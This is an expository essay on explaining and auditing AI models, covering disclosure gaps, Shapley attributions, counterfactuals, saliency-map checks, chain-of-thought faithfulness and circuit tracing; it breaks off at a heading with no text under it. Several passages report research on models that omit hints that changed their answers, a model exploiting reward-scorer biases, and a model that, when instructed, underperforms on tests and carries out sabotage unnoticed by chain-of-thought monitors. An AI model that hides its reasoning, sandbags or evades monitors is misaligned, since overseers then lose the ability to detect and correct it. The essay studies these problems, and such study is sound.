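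The *enforcement gap* is the difference between what the rules require and what anyone checks. Advocates of AI disclosure often cite nutrition labels as a model, so Shen and colleagues looked at how well the United States enforces its labeling rules. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture nonetheless stopped using random sampling to verify labels. From 1998 to 2008 the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. AI disclosures are even harder to check. A laboratory can measure the vitamin C in juice, but nobody can tell from a model's answers whether the company paid its data workers what it claims.

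Even accurate, well-policed disclosures can leave an *impact gap* if companies don't change their behaviour, or change it in an unhelpful way. After American rules required food makers to declare sesame as an allergen, for example, more products listed it as an ingredient, because companies were less likely to be penalised for over-reporting than for under-reporting. People with a sesame allergy then had less choice. Similarly, a developer could list thousands of data sources in no useful order. Customers who object to a model trained on as much of the internet as its developer could collect may also have no alternative, if every capable model was trained that way.

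Much of the evidence for these gaps comes from food and home loans. The California law had just taken effect when Shen and colleagues wrote, so they could examine only the first statements made under it. The case for the specification gap relies least on analogy, because anyone can compare a disclosure's stated purpose with its contents. The lending test in the invented system card also has this gap. If the aim is to show that the model treats applicants fairly, equal approval rates for two sets of names are relevant but not enough.

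They still see value in disclosure, but want each requirement to have a clear aim and a standard format. They also want policy to support journalists, academics and non-profit groups who can interpret the material for everyone else.

### What developers withhold and what they don't know

When a fact is missing from a system card, the developer may have decided not to publish it or may not know it, and readers cannot tell which from the card alone.

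Developers clearly withhold much of the missing information. Anthropic answered that the information was proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google declined to give figures for computing power, saying that competitors could use them to work out its methods, and warned that details of the training data could help someone poison it. AI21 Labs stopped giving the size of its training data, though it presumably still knew the figure. Developers that release their weights also disclose selectively. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of the training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source requires.

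Some of these reasons may be good ones, but in each case the information exists, and a law, a court or a demanding customer could get it out. One way to test a claim that a fact is too hard to provide is to see whether a competitor has provided it. Google pointed to the lack of standard methods for reporting environmental impact, yet IBM and Writer both reported the energy and water that training used. (IBM put the whole cost of its model at about $10 million, which makes it a far smaller project than Gemini, so some of Google's difficulty could be real.)

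No law or court can make a developer publish what it doesn't know. IBM and Writer, which sell mostly to other businesses, both say they lack information about how intensively those customers use their models. Since 2025, the index team has awarded a point to a company that says it doesn't have a fact and names whoever does. This is reasonable when a cloud provider holds the electricity bill, but it doesn't work for the researcher's question of what computation led the model to refuse the loan, because there is nobody to name. That question would remain open even if a judge ordered the company to hand over all its files, including the weights.

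Some facts, such as the overlap between training data and test questions, fall between these cases because the developer could find them out but may not have tried. The indicator requires a company to measure the overlap and publish the result, so a score of zero doesn't show which it failed to do. A duty to publish existing results would have no effect on a company that never measured the overlap, so that company would need a duty to test.

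The distinction matters because people can get it wrong in two ways. A regulator who assumes that the developer is hiding an explanation of the model's behaviour will demand and receive more documents but still not get the explanation. If she assumes that everything about a neural network is unknown, she may accept silence about the training data, which the developer could already describe. Critics accuse some companies of encouraging the second mistake.

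### Holding companies to what they publish

Supporters of disclosure can reply, with good reason, that even a public statement with little detail lets others hold the developer to its claim. If the system card reports equal approval rates and the journalist's own test finds a ten-point gap, the company has a discrepancy to explain. She could not have made that comparison if the company had only given the bank a private assurance.

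There is some evidence that disclosure helps outsiders hold developers to account. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) covers a review by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. The review found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier safety commitments, which would have been much harder to establish if the companies had never published them. Public comparison can also prompt companies to disclose more. Most large American developers promised the Biden administration that they would protect their models' weights from theft, but by the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 signatories had published nothing about how they did so. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies described their measures, and Wan and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to disclosures that companies made for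 the index. The two groups of companies differ, so this isn't a direct before-and-after comparison, but it suggests that a published ranking has some influence.

The same review shows how weak the effect can be. The evaluators noticed that the companies had changed their commitments, but this did not get the commitments restored. Holding a company to a claim takes someone with leverage, such as a regulator, a large customer or a rival with a reason to sue. The juice maker POM Wonderful was able to sue Coca-Cola over how it labelled a pomegranate drink because POM had a competing product and money for lawyers, and the refused applicant has neither.

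The more strictly companies are held to their statements, the more reason they have to be vague, because a vague statement is hard to prove false. It is difficult to imagine what evidence could contradict Google's statement that its datasets "may" include copyrighted material, for example. Holding companies to their disclosures therefore depends on someone other than the developer deciding what a disclosure must contain, and on outsiders having the means to check it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends roughly this under the motto "trust but verify". It would combine published information with third-party evaluations, legal protection for the evaluators, and protection for whistleblowers.

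These measures would help most when a company withholds or misstates information. A whistleblower can reveal the failed lending test, but not a flaw that nobody at the company has noticed. Outside evaluators might find such a flaw if they test for the right thing, but sometimes the public has learned of a problem only after an incident. If a developer honestly reports that its staff looked for security flaws in the code its model writes and found none, others can hold it to the claim that it looked. How strongly that result suggests the code has no such flaws depends on how good the search was, and readers can use the card to judge the search only if it gives enough detail for someone else to repeat it.

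## What explanations of outputs show

The refused applicant can do little with a system card, even a detailed and honest one. She wants to know which facts about her led to the refusal and what would have to change. Researchers have developed several ways to answer her. Most involve changing the model's input, recording its output and summarising the results, without examining the model's internals.

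### Shapley attributions

A feature attribution divides responsibility for an output among the inputs. A "feature" here is an input variable such as income, though researchers who study a network's internals use the word for something else. One widely used method comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley worked out in the early 1950s how to divide a team's winnings among players who contributed unequally.

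For a loan, the features are the players and the model's score is the winnings. Start from the score of a typical applicant, swap in the real applicant's features one at a time, and note how far the score moves at each step. The size of each move depends on the order, so the method averages over every possible order. The attribution to feature *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

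Here *N* is the set of all *n* features, and *S* is any group of features that leaves out *i*. *v(S)* is the model's score when it receives the applicant's real values for the features in *S* and typical values for the rest. The term in square brackets is the change in score from adding *i* to *S*. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

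Suppose the bank's model uses only income and postcode. A typical applicant scores 60. With this applicant's low income and a typical postcode, the score is 50. With her postcode and a typical income, it stays at 60. With both her income and her postcode, it drops to 30.

There are two orders to average. If income comes first, it moves the score from 60 to 50, and postcode then moves it from 50 to 30. If postcode comes first, it changes nothing, and income then moves the score from 60 to 30. Income therefore gets the average of −10 and −30, which is −20, and postcode gets the average of −20 and 0, which is −10. The two attributions add up to −30, the full change in the score. Attributions always add up to the full change, which is part of the method's appeal.

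Now take a second model that simply subtracts 20 points for a low income and 10 for the postcode.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Score of a typical applicant | 60 | 60 |
| Score with low income only | 50 | 40 |
| Score with the postcode only | 60 | 50 |
| Score with both | 30 | 30 |
| Attribution to income | −20 | −20 |
| Attribution to postcode | −10 | −10 |

The applicant would get the same explanation from either model, but the models can give other people different scores. In the first, the postcode lowers the score only for people with low incomes, so a neighbour with a typical income loses nothing. In the second, that neighbour loses 10 points. Someone who suspects the bank of penalising a neighbourhood would want to know which model it uses, and this applicant's attributions can't show that.

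An auditor who collects enough attributions can rule out many possible models. But if the attributions are calculated only from a model's scores, any two models that give the same scores on every input will also get the same attributions, however differently they compute those scores. Collecting more attributions can't distinguish between them.

The figures also depend on whom the bank compares the applicant with. If it compares her with other people on low incomes, the first model starts at 50, income gets 0 and postcode gets −20. Both sets of figures are correct, but one explains why she scored worse than the average applicant and the other why she scored worse than other people on low incomes. If the letter gives only the figures, she can't tell which comparison the bank made.

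When there are more than a few features, researchers estimate Shapley values instead of running every combination. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) used 21 features of real loans from the American lender LendingClub, which give over two million combinations per applicant. They estimated the Shapley values for three small language models with a program called SHAP, using four random orders and five stand-in applicants, which took about 440 model runs per application. They also asked the models how the features affected the outcome. The models' explanations often did not match the SHAP attributions.

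The mismatch between the models' accounts of themselves and SHAP's figures doesn't show which was wrong. SHAP's figures were estimates from only four orders of the features. One of the prompts gave the models only a feature's name and asked whether it would help or hurt an application in general, which is not quite a question about the models' own decisions. The mismatch is still a good reason for a bank not to send out such accounts unchecked.

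Attribution methods also give conflicting results. *Explainable AI does not provide the explanations end-users are asking for* (Rozario and Čevora, 2023), a short paper from a consultancy, cites research in which LIME, SHAP and other methods differed on which features mattered most, and even on whether a feature raised or lowered the score. Most developers in that research chose between methods by rule of thumb, such as picking their favourite. Rozario and Čevora note that a company with a biased model could choose a method that missed the bias.

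### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have led to a different output. Suppose the bank approves anyone who scores at least 55. Under the first model, the bank could tell the applicant that it would have approved her with a typical income, since her score would then have been 60. A typical postcode alone would have given her only 50. Under the second model, a typical income alone would have given her 50 and a typical postcode alone 40, so she would have needed both.

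The counterfactual therefore distinguishes between the two models, which her attributions could not do. It is also more useful to her, because an attribution of −20 for income suggests that a better income would gain her 20 points, when in the first model it would have gained her 30.

Anyone who can run the model can check a counterfactual explanation by submitting the altered application. If the model approves it, the explanation is true, but other changes, such as a larger deposit, might also have led to approval. The explanation doesn't show how the model combined the facts. It also doesn't guarantee that the same change would lead to approval next year, because the bank may have replaced the model by then.

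Finding a good counterfactual normally takes a search through many altered applications, but a language model could write one directly. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested whether counterfactuals written this way are *valid*, meaning that the change flips the model's answer, and *minimal*, meaning that no smaller change would flip it.

Researchers built three small prediction tasks, such as guessing from age and education whether someone earns more than $50,000. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible cases, so they could get a model's answer to every one and see exactly where its answers changed. They then asked each of seven models to explain its predictions with counterfactuals, which are altered cases meant to change the prediction, and ran every altered case in a fresh conversation.

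When the prompt asked only for a counterfactual, the models nearly always gave a valid one, but the changes were far too large. OpenAI's o3 gave a valid answer every time, but when it had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, in 46% of cases it chose the largest house in the dataset, with four floors, four bathrooms, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. When the prompt asked for the smallest change that would work, the models mostly changed too little. On the income task, the share of valid answers fell from 97% to 36%.

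For a loan, the first kind of mistake would be telling the applicant that the bank would have approved her with ten times the income, which is true but doesn't help her. The second would be telling her that another $500 a year would have been enough, when it wouldn't. All seven models are now old, but the generally stronger ones did not do clearly better than the rest, so there is no strong reason to expect that general progress has fixed this. In any case, the bank can easily catch such mistakes by running the altered application before it sends the letter.

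### Adebayo's test of saliency maps

For images, the usual explanation was a saliency map, which highlights pixels. Researchers often judged these maps by eye, and found a map convincing if it picked out the bird in a photograph of a bird. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) gave a simple way to show that such a map might be misleading.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes a test that replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting from the top, until nothing the network learned is left. At each stage, a new saliency map is made for the same image. If a map explains what the network learned, it should change a great deal as the learned weights are replaced.

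Two of the methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same picture throughout the randomisation. Two others, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed. Integrated gradients and another method gave a mixed result. The outline of the bird was still visible after several stages, so someone who looked only at the picture would have missed that the pattern of positive and negative values soon had no correlation with the original.

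In a second test, "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" shuffled the labels of the training images, so that the labels no longer matched what the images showed. The networks memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels and did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the strokes of a handwritten zero, as if the network had recognised the digit.

Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model, and the two looked strikingly similar. A map that shows a bird's outline may therefore show only where the image's edges are, even if a viewer takes it as evidence that the network identified the bird by its outline.

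Later researchers kept using the test but added qualifications. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated it with eight methods and found that those that leave the gradients unmodified responded to randomised weights, but that some measurements depended on how the weights were randomised. According to *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022), Yona and Greenfeld showed in 2021 that the outcome depends partly on the images, so the test shouldn't be the only basis for comparing methods. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats passing the test as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still applies the test to a newer type of image model.

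A saliency map must respond to a network's weights to explain its output, but it can do so and still explain very little. Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) includes two maps for a single photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". The two maps look essentially the same. They show which parts of the image the network used, but not how it used them.

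### A language model's written reasoning

Many language models now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text resembles the explanation people wanted in that it is in plain language and comes before the decision. It can also affect the answer, because a model generates each word from all the text so far. But the text need not include everything that affected the answer, as the loan applications that differed only in religion showed.

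Researchers usually test for such omissions with hints. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. Then they ask again with a hint added, for example that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and they check whether the model's reasoning mentions it.

In a well-known 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint to test whether models acknowledge hints that change their answers. When a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, according to the summary in Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). Chen and colleagues also found that when further training rewarded models for using hints, the models used them more but mentioned them in less than 2% of cases.

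Young then ran the same six kinds of hint on 12 models with openly available weights, using 498 questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint least often, in 39.7% of its cases, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale most often, in 89.9%. How a model was trained predicted this rate better than its size did.

These percentages depend heavily on what researchers count as acknowledging a hint. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that appealed to someone's opinion, two of the classifiers agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict. Young also counted keywords and found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, which he takes as a sign that models recognise the influence and suppress it. A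 simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

It is also unclear whether reasoning that omits a hint is false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It notes that the opposite error is also possible, since a model may mention a hint while checking its answer even though the hint had no influence. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes several ways a hint could have an unseen effect. It might lead the model into an argument that it would otherwise have recognised as bad, or it might bias many small choices of wording and emphasis, none of which looks wrong. To distinguish these possibilities, the paper restarts the model from different points in its reasoning and tracks how the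 likely answer changes.

In the second case, each step in the text could be a real step towards the answer, but the text would still leave out why the model took those steps and not others. That omission is serious for the refused applicant, because the missing influence could be her religion. It may matter less to someone who only wants to catch a model doing something dangerous. OpenAI and others use the term *monitorability* for how well an observer can identify particular things about a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. A model about to break into a computer system probably has to plan, and a monitor can look for the plan even if the text is otherwise incomplete.

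Monitorability has recently got worse. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* was still reassuring, because a model that can't control what it writes in its reasoning can't easily hide anything there. Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that Astra controlled its reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. Gizmodo quotes the model's system card as describing a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

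OpenAI notes that the findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. It also found no sign that Astra hides reasoning in innocent-looking text. If that's right, Astra can conceal only what it can work out without writing it down, so the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. All of this evidence comes from OpenAI's own testing, but a company has little reason to exaggerate a flaw in its own product.

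The limit may not last. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that as models get better at predicting text, they also get better at reasoning without writing anything down. Some architecture changes have the same effect, while reinforcement learning and training on text that other models wrote can increase a model's control over what it writes. The researchers call these measures imperfect proxies, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

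Some outsiders had a related worry about Astra's architecture, which uses looped transformers. These pass their internal values through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more computation between one written word and the next. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were less concerned about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until people could no longer read the reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting non-profit, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

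### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks it is a mistake to build an unreadable model and then try to explain it. For high-stakes decisions, she wants models simple enough to read.

Her main argument against explanations is that they can't be completely faithful to the model they explain. The explanations she has in mind are usually second models that imitate the first. If the imitation were perfect, the bank could throw away the original and use the explanation instead. If it matches the original 90% of the time, it is wrong about one applicant in ten, and nobody knows which one.

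An imitation can also match the outputs for the wrong reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race had an effect even after accounting for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use age and criminal history in a more complicated way than ProPublica's model allowed. Both are correlated with race, so race could have picked up the difference. (It wouldn't follow that COMPAS is fair. A system can harm one group more than another without using race as an input.)

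This is a strong argument against imitations, but Rudin's claim that explanations "must be wrong" is too broad. A tested counterfactual is a true statement about the original model, even though it leaves out nearly everything.

Rudin also argues that readable models lose less accuracy than people assume. When the data are structured and the features are meaningful, she says, complicated and simple models often perform about the same. When her group predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%, and being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data and improve the predictions. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about a defendant. Rudin reports that a model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, predicts new arrests equally well. The smaller model also leaves fewer opportunities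 for data-entry mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of all COMPAS forms will contain an error.

This makes Rudin's advice persuasive for the bank, which has a table of income, debts and payment history. That is the kind of data she means, and a language model is a strange choice for it. Her advice is much less helpful for a model that writes software or answers medical questions, because nobody has a three-rule replacement for one. She argues that researchers can build some interpretability even into image recognition without losing accuracy, but the resulting models are still far from ones a person can read.

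Her proposal also assumes that people who can read a model will use it better. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018; final version 2021) tested this with 3,800 people in four experiments. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model had either two features or eight, and participants saw either only its result or also its workings, which were a list of amounts to add up. The predictions were practically identical for everyone, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

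People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were much better at predicting its output than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. But on ordinary apartments, they didn't follow their model's output any more closely, although following it more closely would have made their estimates more accurate.

The model priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there were. More surprisingly, people who could see the model's workings, including that $350,000, corrected the price less than people who couldn't. A second experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices gave the same result. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups' corrections did not differ significantly in either experiment.

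Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that seeing the model's workings distracted people from the apartment. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimate before they saw the model, and those who then saw its workings corrected its mistakes better than before. In the fourth, some participants saw a note that the apartment's configuration was unusual, and among them the difference between people who saw the workings and people who didn't essentially disappeared. The problem was therefore at least partly distraction, and it was fairly easy to fix once identified.

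Rudin could fairly object that these were members of the public, paid a couple of dollars to price apartments, while her examples involve experts who work with a model for months. A loan officer is somewhere in between. The experiments show that a bank shouldn't assume its officers will catch more errors because they can see how the score adds up, though they don't show that readable models are a bad idea. The bank should plant some errors to test whether its officers do catch more.

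### Krishnan's objection

The philosopher Maya Krishnan doubts that interpretability should be a requirement. According to the summary of her paper in Pedeferri's *Against Interpretability* (2021), she finds the concept unclear because people who demand it rarely specify whether they want to understand the prediction, the inner workings or the justification. Knowing what caused an output is also different from knowing whether it was justified. A person who explained an answer by describing their neurons firing would be describing its causes without giving any reasons for it.

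She also argues that people want interpretability as a means to something else, such as fairness or reliability, which they may be able to get in other ways. If the worry is that the bank discriminates by race, swapping the names on applications and comparing approval rates tests for that more directly than any attribution does. Rozario and Čevora make a similar point about medicine. Doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody knows, because trials have shown that they work.

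Rudin and Krishnan both think that after-the-fact explanations of complicated models get more trust than they deserve. But Krishnan would accept an unreadable model that does well on the right tests, while Rudin would ask why the bank needs one when a readable model does just as well. For credit scoring, Rudin's question is hard to answer. Where no readable model is good enough, the choice is between testing an unreadable model, as Krishnan suggests, and not using one.

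In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote suggests a more practical approach for medicine, where he argues that opacity is a problem insofar as it makes it harder to ensure that a model works beyond the data it learned from, or to help doctors make good decisions with it. Trials at other hospitals can address the first problem directly. The second is harder because a doctor has to judge whether the model is wrong about a particular patient, which she can't determine from its average accuracy.

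The refused applicant has the same difficulty if the bank's file contains a missed payment that belongs to someone with a similar name. The model may be fair and accurate on average and pass every test Krishnan could ask for, but the applicant will find the mistake only if someone tells her which facts counted against her. She needs an explanation, but a correct list of the facts that mattered would be enough, without an account of the model's inner workings.

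Testing also has drawbacks. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan, 2020) describes behavioural audits as valuable but too slow to apply to large numbers of algorithms. An auditor must also decide what to vary. A bank worried about racial bias knows to swap the names, but it will not try rewording the sentence about a second income unless someone already suspects the wording matters.

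## What study of a model's internals shows

A researcher with the model's weights can record what the model computes from each application, and may come across an influence that no auditor thought to test for. But these records are a huge quantity of unlabelled numbers.

One well-developed way to make sense of them has four steps. Researchers record the activations, split them into features, link the features into a circuit, and then change a feature to see whether the output changes as the circuit predicts. ("Feature" from here on means a pattern of activations that stands for a concept, not an input variable such as income.)

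### Splitting activations into features

Anyone who can run a model on their own computers can easily record its activations, but a single activation rarely has a single meaning. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains that the likely reason is *superposition*. A model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, the units that produce many of its activations, so it spreads each concept over many neurons.

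A tiny model with only two activations could represent three US states by encoding Texas as (1, 0), California as (−0.5, 0.87) and Ohio as (−0.5, −0.87). The first activation is −0.5 for both California and Ohio, so it can't distinguish them on its own. The two activations together distinguish all three states, as long as the states come up one at a time. If California and Ohio come up together, their patterns add to (−1, 0), which is Texas with the sign reversed. Superposition therefore works best when only a few concepts are active at once.

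A *sparse autoencoder*, the kind of auxiliary network that failed to find race inside Gemma, relies on this. It takes a list of activations **x** and calculates how strongly each feature is present:

$$\mathbf{a} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}\,\mathbf{x})$$

*W_enc* is a grid of numbers with one row per feature, and each row measures how well the activations match that feature's pattern. JumpReLU sets any result below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. In the tiny model, the rows could be the three patterns. For the activations (1, 0), the matches are 1 for Texas and −0.5 for each of the other two, so only Texas remains.

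The network then multiplies each active feature's output pattern by its strength and adds up the results. Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss, which for one layer looks like this in the version Ameisen and colleagues use:

$$L = \|\hat{\mathbf{y}} - \mathbf{y}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i \tanh\bigl(c\,\|W_{dec,i}\|\,a_i\bigr)$$

Here **y** is what the network has to reproduce and **ŷ** is its output. For a sparse autoencoder, **y** is the input activations. The first term penalises differences between **ŷ** and **y**.

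The second term penalises the use of many features. Because tanh rises from 0 and levels off near 1, every clearly active feature adds about the same penalty, whatever its strength, and the sum is roughly a count of active features. *W_dec,i* is the output pattern of feature *i*. Including its size prevents the network from reducing the penalty by shrinking the strengths and enlarging the patterns. The constant *c* sets how quickly the penalty levels off, and λ sets its weight relative to accuracy. Without the penalty, the network could use thousands of features at once, and researchers would be little better off than with the original neurons.

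The loss does not measure what a feature means, so researchers interpret features after training. They collect the passages of text that activate a feature and choose a label that seems to fit them.

### Linking features into a circuit

A list of active features doesn't show how one leads to another. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda noted that these connections are hard to trace because a sparse autoencoder's features typically combine a very large number of neurons, each of which responds to its input in its own nonlinear way. They explored *transcoders*, which approximate what a layer does to its input. The loss is of the same kind as a sparse autoencoder's, but **y** is now the layer's output.

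Ameisen and colleagues used a version in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of every later layer. The largest one they trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active for each fragment of text.

Substituting the transcoder for the layers it imitates gives a *replacement model*. For a particular prompt, the researchers add corrections so that its activations match the original's exactly. They also hold fixed the model's *attention patterns*, which determine what information the model moves from one word to another. The direct effect of one feature on another is then a simple multiplication:

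$$A_{s \rightarrow t} = a_s\,w_{s \rightarrow t}$$

*a_s* is the strength of the source feature, and *w* is the weight of its connection to the target. All the effects on a target add up to its input before the threshold. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program removes the least influential features, typically nine in ten. This loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explained. Researchers then group related features by hand and draw the main paths from the prompt to the answer.

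### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies this method to a prompt that breaks off just before naming the capital of the state Dallas is in. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes it with "Austin". The model could first identify the state as Texas and then recall its capital, or it could have memorised the link between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences in its training data.

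The graph contained both routes. Features for Dallas strengthened features for Texas, while features for "capital" strengthened a group the researchers labelled "say a capital". The Texas features and the "say a capital" group together strengthened "say Austin". The graph also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. The researchers tested it by changing features in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "capital" features, "say a capital" weakened and the Texas features hardly changed. When they suppressed "say a capital", Claude gave answers that weren't capitals.

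The researchers tested the middle step most directly by swapping the features for one state with those for another. They ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features stood for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. Claude answered "Sacramento", even though the prompt still contained "Dallas".

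An attribution over the words of the prompt could not have shown this, because it would be the same for a model that first identifies the state as Texas and one that has memorised the answer for every city, as long as their answers always match. The circuit analysis adds a causal claim about an intermediate step, which an experiment can refute. If Claude had kept answering "Austin" after the swap, that would have been evidence against the claim.

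The difference could matter when a developer updates a model. If Texas moved its capital and the developer corrected that one fact, the first model would give the new answer for every city in the state, while the second would need a separate correction for each city.

The method's results sometimes contradict what researchers expect. Lindsey and colleagues assumed that Claude picked the rhyme for a couplet's second line only when it reached the end of that line, but they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active before the line began. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, Claude wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". They found such features in only about half the poems they examined, which may mean that Claude doesn't always plan or that the transcoder missed some of the planned words.

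The swap doesn't show how much of Claude's usual answer comes from the Texas route and how much from the shortcut. That is hard to infer because an intervention can change an answer through a route that normally plays a small part, as another case in the same paper shows. Researchers had trained a model to exploit known biases in an automated scoring system, one of which favoured recipes with chocolate. When a user asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". This answer came mostly from features for ordinary recipe ingredients and only weakly from the features that represented the scoring biases. Yet suppressing the bias features was enough to change the answer to "vegetables". The researchers suppressed each feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal value, which goes further than switching it off.

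### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even those capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

One reason is that the transcoder is an imperfect copy. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, its reconstruction error was 21.7% on the measure Ameisen and colleagues used. When they ran a replacement for a small 18-layer research model without the corrections, it picked the same next word as the original in only half of cases, on prompts that left out the most predictable words. The corrections make the numbers match, but nobody can interpret the corrections. In one example, a user hid a request for password-stealing software in scrambled capital letters, and Claude refused. Almost everything in the graph for the scrambled words was correction, so the researchers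 couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

The method also takes attention patterns as given, which are sometimes the interesting part. For example, Claude chose option B, 1945, in a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph showed that a feature for the correct option led to the answer "B", but not how Claude identified 1945 as correct. The method can't even explain an induction head, the component that completes "ABABA", although older methods could. It shows that the model repeated an earlier word, but not why it selected that word.

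Different circuits can fit the same behaviour. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tested cross-layer transcoders on a toy model whose true computation was known. The transcoder could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gave the same outputs, and common sparsity penalties encouraged it to do so. The paper also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where two types of transcoder sometimes implied sharply different circuits for the same behaviour.

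Ameisen and colleagues had seen something similar with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". A transcoder confined to single layers produced a path through seven successive Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version merged them all in the first layer. The shorter path is easier to read, but if the model uses the longer one, the cross-layer graph is wrong about how the model works.

In the Dallas example, a transcoder that turns long chains into short ones could produce a direct connection from Dallas to Austin even if Claude didn't have one. The evidence for the Texas step is stronger, because the swap tested it in Claude itself.

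Interventions can be weaker evidence than they seem. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several features at once, tried different layers, and used the one with the largest effect. Their graphs predicted effects fairly well a few layers after a change and much worse many layers later. For some effects inside the model, their intervention method guarantees agreement with the graph, so they regard changes in the model's output as the most important check.

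Reading a graph also takes a lot of expert work, because even after pruning it often has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections. The labels can be wrong too. In a study of addition, the researchers labeled a feature as representing sums that end in 5, when it actually represented adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. They could correct the label by checking the feature against every sum in the test, but nobody can check every case of a concept such as "refusal".

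Some concepts don't correspond to a single feature. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completed with the word "during" but found no feature that was active for all twelve, because the transcoder had split the concept into narrower pieces. Researchers have to group these pieces by hand, and someone else might group them differently.

Researchers in the field acknowledge that much remains unsolved. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) is a joint work by people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, and several non-profits and universities. Ameisen and colleagues cite it for the general approach of breaking a network into parts, describing them, working out how they interact, and testing the result.

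### The Jacobian lens

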